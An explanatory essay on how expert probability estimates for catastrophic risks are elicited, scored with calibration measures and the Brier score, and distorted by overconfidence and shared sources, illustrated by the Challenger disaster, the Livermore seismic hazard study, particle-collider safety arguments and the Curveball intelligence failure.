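# Calibration and source diversity in expert estimates of catastrophic risk

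## What an expert probability is and how its quality is measured

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts and recording their reasons. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time. A road authority can estimate next year's road deaths from those of the last ten years, but nobody has a comparable count for a meltdown in a new type of reactor, a pandemic from an engineered virus or human extinction. Probabilities for such catastrophes usually come from experts. The trustworthiness of these estimates depends on how well the experts quantify their uncertainty, and on whether they made their estimates independently or all relied on the same study, model or colleague.

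Expert elicitation developed in nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt at a standard procedure, opened it to scientific review, and found that its experts differed widely. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) describe how the method spread to other fields and when it is appropriate. They consider a panel unnecessary for quantities that can be observed, such as the speed of light, or that have long records and an agreed way of projecting them forward. A panel is also useless for questions on which no relevant science exists, such as the behaviour of a god. It is best suited to quantities that researchers could measure in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans.

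In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk that draws on his own studies of climate and energy questions, Granger Morgan cautions that people can know a great deal about a topic and still be unable to predict it. He thinks experts' predictive ability is more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. His caution therefore applies more strongly to catastrophes such as wars and deliberate releases of pathogens, which depend heavily on that behavior. For AI, the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction is so unlike any past event that nobody can infer its odds from past cases. The value of such an estimate depends partly on how anyone could check it.

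### Probabilities and percentiles

For an event, such as the failure of a dam before 2040, an expert gives a probability. For a quantity, such as the number of deaths if the dam fails, she usually gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third, so the first and third enclose a 90% range.

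Analysts ask for numbers because the same word can mean different probabilities to different people. Morgan reports that members of a committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to the uncertainty words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude across this small group.

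The order of the questions matters too. People who start from a best guess tend to adjust it too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring, so Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last. In his example, a colleague puts the longest possible drive to the airport at 45 minutes. Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer. The colleague remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes.

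### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% probability, about 20% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as her forecast every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts do not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A forecaster is overconfident if her probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, or her ranges too narrow, for how accurate she is.

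If a calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside them. Colson and Cooke calculate that such an expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time by chance, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. They applied a test of this kind to the records of 33 elicitation studies, most of which had asked each expert ten questions with checkable answers. Of the 320 experts, all established specialists answering questions from their own fields, 87 passed at the conventional 5% threshold and 233 failed. Cooke's method for weighting experts builds on the same scores.

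The ranges are most often too narrow. Morgan shows that for more than two decades, physicists' recommended ranges for the speed of light excluded the value they now accept. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) cites 90% ranges that contained the truth as little as half the time, and reports three experiments on why this happens. The experiments asked about quantities with a known spread, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. Participants judged the spread roughly right, but they did not widen their answers further to allow for their own uncertainty about the typical value. They were aware of that uncertainty but did not know how to turn it into a wider range.

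Experts are better calibrated than the public but still overconfident. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts and 1,459 laypeople gave 75% ranges for four outcomes. A calibrated person's ranges should contain the true value for three of the four on average. The median expert's ranges did so for two, and the median layperson's for none. Four outcomes of one pandemic are a limited test, though, because a single misjudgment of how fast the virus would spread could make several answers wrong.

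### The Brier score

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. In its modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score.

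Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states f. Her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². She controls only the second term, so her expected score is lowest when she states p, which makes that term zero. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

A Brier score means little in isolation, because low scores come easily when almost nothing happens. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability; then

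Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who states b every time. Resolution measures discrimination as the average squared gap between the share of events that happened within each group and the overall share b. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each group and the share of events that happened in it. Both averages weight each group by its size.

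Three forecasters assign probabilities to the same 100 events, of which 10 happen. Forecaster A says 10% every time. A's squared error is 0.81 for each of the 10 events that happen and 0.01 for each of the other 90, so A's score, the average, is 0.09. Forecaster B says 40% for 20 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% for the remaining 80, of which 2 happen. B's score is 0.0675. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B discriminates between more and less likely events. Forecaster C sorts the events into the same two groups as B but is overconfident, saying 80% for the 20 and 1% for the 80.

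| Forecaster | Base-rate uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0675 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.0322 | 0.0997 |

C scores worse than A, who cannot tell one event from another, but is more useful on a panel. An analyst who knew C's record could read each 80% as 40% and each 1% as 2.5% and get B's score, whereas no adjustment could improve A's. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always repair calibration but can never add resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the whole decomposition from this idea. Calibration error is how much recalibration improves the score (0.0997 − 0.0675 for C), and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts then score than the base rate (0.09 − 0.0675).

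Real forecasters can do well on both calibration and resolution. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 numerical forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit issued between 2005 and 2011. The mean Brier score was 0.074, which is base-rate uncertainty (0.240) minus resolution (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). Resolution accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's experts were overconfident, while the intelligence analysts were underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than their discrimination warranted. Mandel and Barnes adjusted the forecasts away from 50% with a formula that turns 75% into about 92%, which reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They had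 tuned the formula to these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

A base-rate uncertainty of 0.240 means that about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, since 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The analysts' record therefore comes from forecasts of events that happened about half the time.

### Why rare events defeat the test

Suppose one expert puts the annual probability of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and a century passes without the disaster. The probability of this was 0.999^100, or about 0.905, under the higher estimate and 0.9999^100, or about 0.990, under the lower one. The ratio between them is about 1.09, so someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 52% chance. They would need about 3,300 years without the disaster to favour it by 20 to 1.

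The Brier score also barely registers errors in very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 40% when the true probability is 50% scores 0.01 worse per forecast, on average, than one who gives the true probability. One who says 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 scores only 0.00000081 worse, although she has understated the danger tenfold. As long as the event has not happened, a forecast of zero gets the best score.

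Seismologists meet the same difficulty, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish between the forecasts. One test case sets the true probability at 1 in 1,000 and compares an exactly correct forecast with rivals ranging from a tenth of that value to four times it, using 2,000 to 20,000 separate forecasts. A seismologist can get that many by dividing a region into small cells, but yearly forecasts of a global catastrophe would take millennia to reach the same number. Pooling different kinds of catastrophe would raise the count, but Murphy's split assumes repeated forecasts of one class of event, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, and a base rate taken across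 wars, epidemics and share prices has no clear meaning.

An expert's score should cover every forecasting occasion, including those when no disaster occurred. If only disasters count, an expert who predicted one every year has a perfect record. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma: "always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Proper scores that give extra weight to extremes are also legitimate, but the simulations in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) suggest that they add little power to tell good forecasts from bad.

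An expert who states a 95th percentile leaves the worst 5% of outcomes undescribed, and the catastrophe usually lies there. A complete probability distribution would cover those outcomes, but it is hard to check how well it does so. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) reviews proofs that proper scores cannot distinguish forecasts by their tails (how probability falls off towards extreme values), and casts doubt on whether whole collections of such scores can.

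Analysts score experts on other questions, which resolve sooner, and hope that the skill carries over to catastrophic risk. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) describes the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Good calibration on next year's elections shows that a person handles uncertainty well, but it is much weaker evidence that she understands what could end civilisation.

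### The number of experts and the number of grounds

Source diversity is the degree to which the judgments of a panel's members rest on different evidence, methods and interests, so that the members do not share the same errors. It is a property of the panel, whereas calibration and discrimination are properties of a forecaster's record.

Suppose twelve engineers each put the annual chance of a dam failing at about 1 in 5,000. Their agreement is less reassuring if they all took their flood statistics, the most important input, from one hydrological study, because a mistake in that study would shift all twelve estimates together. Twelve more engineers who had read the same study would only repeat the mistake. A single geologist who worked from the sediment of ancient floods would probably add more information than the second dozen. Statisticians can express the effect of shared evidence as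 an effective number of experts, which may be far below the actual number. The definition of source diversity should also cover interests, because if the dam's owner employs all twelve engineers, they may lean the same way even with separate evidence.

A good calibration score does not protect against this. Calibration is averaged over many questions, so a person's mistakes can partly cancel, but the dam is only one question. An engineer with an excellent record who trusts the faulty flood study is wrong about this dam along with everyone else, and she is still only one source.

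For the same reason, Morgan advises choosing experts for an elicitation from all the major perspectives in the field, even those with few adherents, rather than seeking the representative sample an opinion poll needs. The number of panel members who hold a view is therefore poor evidence of how common that view is in the field.

His interviews also show how an analyst can find out what a judgment rests on. He likes to bring a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation at stake. The colleague may remark that an answer conflicts with a research group's work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten that work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows it well but discounts it because of doubts about how the group calibrates its instrument. An analyst who saw only the probability would not learn of those doubts. If three other panel members share them, the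 analyst needs to know whether each examined the instrument or all heard the doubts from the same person.

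## How one confident expert comes to determine a risk estimate

Often a minister or project manager asks one specialist for a risk estimate and uses it without consulting a panel. Even when several specialists answer, one can determine the result. People decide whom to ask partly by reputation, and they tend to believe the adviser who sounds most certain. The estimate then goes into reports and models, often without the doubts about it, much as the claims of the informant "Curveball" went into American assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

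### Fame and accuracy

Tetlock's study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is relevant to choosing whom to ask. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. For a typical question, the experts gave probabilities to three possible futures for a country or an economy: things would stay roughly the same, move one way, or move the other. Tetlock scored their estimates once he knew the outcome. As a group, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three futures the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

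Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made little difference to the scores, and thinking style mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many sources and doubt that any single theory is enough. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs making long-range predictions in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away whatever did not fit their theory.

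The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock's explanation is that a single theory and a decisive story make for good broadcasting, even though they hurt forecasts. His data cannot show whether fame makes people overconfident or overconfident people become famous. Either way, fame is a reason for caution when choosing an adviser. However, the study covers political events that happen often, and an expert on reactor safety has better theory to work with than an expert on the future of a government. Prominence is poor evidence of calibration, but it does not show that a particular well-known expert is wrong.

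### Why confidence persuades

Listeners use an adviser's confidence to judge how much she knows, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had each stated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. The second and third experiments showed that this was partly because the advisers' confidence affected the students' judgments of how much each adviser knew.

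A preference for confident advisers can reward worse forecasts. Suppose two advisers recommend stocks that rise 70% of the time, but one always gives the probability as 70% and the other as 95%. The first has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The second has 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. A client who remembers only which stocks they recommended will see two equally good records, and may prefer the second adviser because she sounded surer.

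Listeners give confidence less weight once they can compare it with results. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on testimony. In the second, according to a 2007 digest of the research, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure, and they now found the uncertain witness more credible.

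MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached a similar result in two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Participants believed the witness whose confidence matched her accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. When they knew nothing else about a witness, they relied on her confidence. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless other cues suggest that the matter is nearly certain. Advisers in that research could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions.

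So people can correct for overconfidence, but only after they see an error. Participants in the witness experiments saw one within minutes. An expert on rare catastrophes may work for a whole career without an outcome that exposes an error in her estimates. As the earlier comparison of 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10,000 showed, it can take millennia of experience to tell two such estimates apart. Her audience is therefore like the participants before they learned of the witness's mistake. Errors on other subjects could help people judge her confidence instead, if somebody collects them.

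### Choosing an adviser and averaging advisers

Soll and Larrick (2009) studied how people revise a numerical estimate after seeing another person's. Participants usually either chose one of the two estimates or averaged them. Soll and Larrick compared these strategies using a model with three variables: the probability that a person can identify the better estimate, the difference in accuracy between the two sources, and their redundancy, meaning how far they share the same errors. Averaging did better across a wide range of conditions. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged, yet they favoured choosing.

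Some algebra shows why averaging is hard to beat. Suppose two experts make unbiased and independent errors, with standard deviations s₁ for the better expert and s₂ for the worse. The average of their estimates has a mean squared error of

(s₁² + s₂²) / 4

which is smaller than s₁², the better expert's own, as long as s₂ is less than about 1.73 times s₁. Within that limit the average beats even a person who always knows which expert is better. A real chooser sometimes picks the wrong one, and does so more often if she goes by confidence. The advantage shrinks when the experts share errors: with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the limit falls from 1.73 to about 1.3.

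A large body of research shows that people listen to advice too little, which counts against the idea that they defer heavily to experts. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. A person who first says 100, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They quickly formed a view of an adviser's reputation, and how they revised it suggests that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. *Seeking advice* describes the underweighting of other people's estimates as the most consistent finding in the field.

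The two findings are compatible, because discounting advice depends on having an opinion to defend. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) likewise argue that a prior opinion biases how people weigh advice. A minister who has never considered the annual chance of a reactor meltdown has no estimate of her own, so discounting gives her little protection against a bad one. If she hears two experts, she may average their estimates. A bad estimate is most likely to mislead her when her staff, or the experts' own organisation, pass on only one number.

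If experts treat colleagues' estimates as the participants in these studies treated advice, the expert whose initial estimate is furthest from the others' will revise it too little, however good the others' reasons are. If the panel then combines its members' estimates, the result will reflect that insufficient revision.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates a very small probability has assumed that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows from this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. The expert's figure is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument. The decision maker needs P(X):

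P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%.

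Retraction rates offer one check on whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is reasonable. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database. Under a statistical model in the same research, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got the scrutiny that the leading ones get. Retractions catch only conspicuous failures, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription. Most of these errors would not overturn a conclusion, and Ord and colleagues accept that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer mistakes than those in medicine.

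Physics has had its own failures, however. Ord and colleagues separate errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory, which checking the arithmetic would not catch. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error. They left out the contribution of lithium-7 and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating.

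P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone has an idea of its value for particle accelerators. The result depends heavily on this value. If the catastrophe in the example had a one in a million chance of happening when the argument fails, instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about two in a billion. The formula therefore gives a strong reason not to accept the one in a billion estimate as it stands, but it does little to support any particular replacement.

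A flaw could also mean that the report overstated the danger, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also reply to the objection that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. With no plausible mechanism, they say, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept safety reports as written, the remaining 10% raises the estimate in the example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

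Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different form of matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we see. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

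The safety case contained a flaw that the experts who relied on it had missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not concealed a danger.

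The physicist Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote the main analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce a dangerous black hole. The analysis concluded that there was no significant risk and gave no probability. But in a talk at Oxford, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That number may be sensible if we assume the physics is right, but no amount of evidence about human reasoning could justify that much confidence in a chain of argument. A court or government that treats it as the chance of disaster is implicitly assuming that there is no chance of a mistake.

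The written analysis is more reliable than the spoken number because it combines separate arguments. The first is that such black holes would evaporate. The second is that, if they did not, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, as a dangerous one must. If both arguments fail, the survival of dense stars under cosmic-ray bombardment still rules out the kind of black hole that would consume the Earth quickly. In the earlier example, adding a second argument with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure would reduce the chance that both fail to 1 in a million. A colleague who checks and endorses the first argument may catch a slip in it, but if she accepts the same theory, she does not reduce the largest risk of error.

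### The Space Shuttle: a low estimate prevails

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report about how NASA had estimated the danger. The appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

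NASA had better evidence in the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had gone through that record and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for early design faults that engineers had since fixed, and thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the time could reach 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

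For the main engines, which burned liquid fuel, he collected four separate estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Chance per mission of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose figure was more than 300 times lower than theirs. Feynman also made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. At about 500 seconds a mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems.

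NASA officials dismissed the record of past rockets because those flights were unmanned. They wrote that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials said they relied on engineering judgment instead of statistics, but the engineers thought failure was much more likely than the officials did.

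The officials treated warnings in the same way. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers intended the beam not to crack. The officials had also fitted a mathematical model of the erosion to data points that differed from its curve by up to a factor of two. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, they had reported P(X|A) for an argument that their own data contradicted.

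Challenger was lost on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss by then would have been 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 22%. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

Management was an institution, but it gave a single estimate, as a lone expert would. The people who disagreed worked for the same organisation or its contractors, and anyone who asked could get their estimates. Management also had an interest in a low figure, and Feynman suspected that it exaggerated reliability to outsiders, its own staff or both.

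### The Livermore study: a high estimate dominates

One expert can also push an estimate too high. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated earthquake hazard for 69 nuclear power plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, where strong earthquakes are too rare to estimate the hazard by counting them. Eleven seismicity experts mapped earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in them. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. Livermore paired each seismicity expert with each ground-motion expert to calculate the yearly probability that shaking at a site would exceed a given level. The utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute did its own study with six teams of experts. At most sites the two studies' mean hazards were very different, but their medians were much closer.

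A single extreme answer would produce a gap between the mean and the median. Suppose four of five experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth says 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. If the other four all halved their estimates, the mean would hardly change. An unusually low estimate affects the mean much less, because it can reduce it by at most one expert's share.

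The Livermore case has become known as the study in which one ground-motion expert drove up the mean hazard, and the official documents support part of this account. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) came from a committee that the nuclear regulator and its partners set up to explain the disagreement. It warns that under equal weighting one outlier's indefensibly high probability can "swamp out" everybody else's, producing an answer that nobody, including the outlier, considers representative of the field. It adds that this had happened in some studies, but it does not identify the studies or an expert. Analysts who applied the Livermore inputs at one site ran the calculation with four ground-motion experts as well as with all five, which suggests that they wanted to see how much the fifth mattered.

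A single outlier among the ground-motion experts cannot explain all of the drop in the hazard estimates when the study was revised. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. The mean hazard at a ground acceleration of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, fell by a factor of 5 to 30. New ground-motion inputs reduced it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. New seismicity inputs, which did not depend on the ground-motion experts, reduced it by a factor of about 5. The medians also fell.

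Much of the seismicity problem came from the way Livermore had put its questions. Seismologists describe earthquake frequency with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship,

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. In the 1980s the experts filled in questionnaires that asked for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. Small doubts about b become large ones at high magnitudes. Lowering b from 1.0 to 0.9 with a unchanged makes earthquakes of magnitude 7 five times as frequent. In reality a and b tend to vary together, so treating them as separate uncertainties admits combinations that no seismologist would defend. In the second round, interviewers showed the experts what their earlier answers implied and asked directly how many earthquakes they expected at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred values changed little, but their uncertainty shrank considerably.

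The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its partners later adopted a structured procedure for such panels, largely because the two studies disagreed. The committee argued against automatic equal weights partly because a panel is a small sample of a field. With equal weights, the only advocate of a model on a panel of five gets a fifth of the weight, but he would get a ninth if the panel grew to nine and none of the newcomers shared his view. The committee therefore allowed the person running the panel to give an outlier less weight.

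Discounting an expert as an outlier is risky if the only reason is distance from the group. An engineer who said 1 in 100 would have been an outlier in a room of Shuttle managers. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier more narrowly, as someone whose interpretation differs greatly from the others and also lacks good support in logic or data. Ullian's figure would have met that standard of support, since he based it on data from 2,900 flights, while the managers' figure would have failed it.

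## How intelligence agencies check sources and state confidence

An unusual claim deserves weight when good evidence supports it, but intelligence analysts usually cannot see the evidence. They rarely meet the informants whose reports they read, and foreign agencies may refuse to tell them where a report came from. Agencies have therefore made rules for grading sources, tracing claims to their origin and stating how sure they are. In the United States, Congress and the agencies tightened these rules after the 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, which had based its judgment about biological weapons largely on one informant.

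### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates they had said only that Iraq could have them. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by a presidential inquiry known as the WMD Commission, reconstructs how the agencies went wrong.

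The new judgment depended mostly on the claim that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. That claim came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's collector of reports from human sources, which circulated them to the other agencies. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. There were four, and they had contributed very unequally:

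| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA declared his reports fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT declared him a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate |
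| A fourth source | 1 | The details remain classified |

The agencies' language became firmer over the same period. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 the agency's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production.

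Nobody had vetted Curveball. Defense HUMINT officials told the Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. Analysts could check whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but they could not establish whether he had worked where he claimed. The foreign intelligence service refused to let American interviewers question him and had said several times that he spoke no English. An American official met him once, in May 2000, and found that he spoke excellent English and appeared to have a hangover. The meeting was for a medical test of his claim to have been present at a biological accident, and the result was inconclusive.

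After the invasion, investigators checked the man's background. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the secret programme. The people he named as its designers had never heard of him. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers. Most of these checks would have been very difficult while Saddam Hussein was in power.

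In 2001, before the war, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the route his mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They also blamed deception for the failed searches for the factories. If an analyst thinks a wall is just as likely with a weapons programme as without one, seeing the wall cannot change her mind. The analysts had some reason to suspect deception, since Iraq had hidden a much larger programme from them before the 1991 Gulf War. But they seem never to have considered that the searches might have failed because there was nothing to find. When CIA interviewers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

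The number of reports also made the claim seem better supported than it was. The Commission observes that frequent reports on one topic in the president's daily briefing look like confirmation even when they all come from the same source. Suppose that, before hearing from an informant, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the mobile factories exist and a 10% chance that he would invent them if they did not exist. His reports can multiply the odds by 10 at most, which raises the probability to about 71%. That limit is the same for 100 reports as for one if a determined liar could write them all. If the analyst mistakes three of his reports for the work of three independent people, and multiplies the odds by 10 for each, she arrives at 99.6%.

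Detail makes a source's report more credible only if a liar could not have supplied it. The parts of Curveball's account that analysts could corroborate came from published literature or concerned places that other people may have been able to enter. Analysts also used Curveball to corroborate his own account. After the invasion, troops found two trailers, and he identified components in photographs as similar to those he had described. A CIA assessment presented the trailers as probable weapons plants, but investigators later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen.

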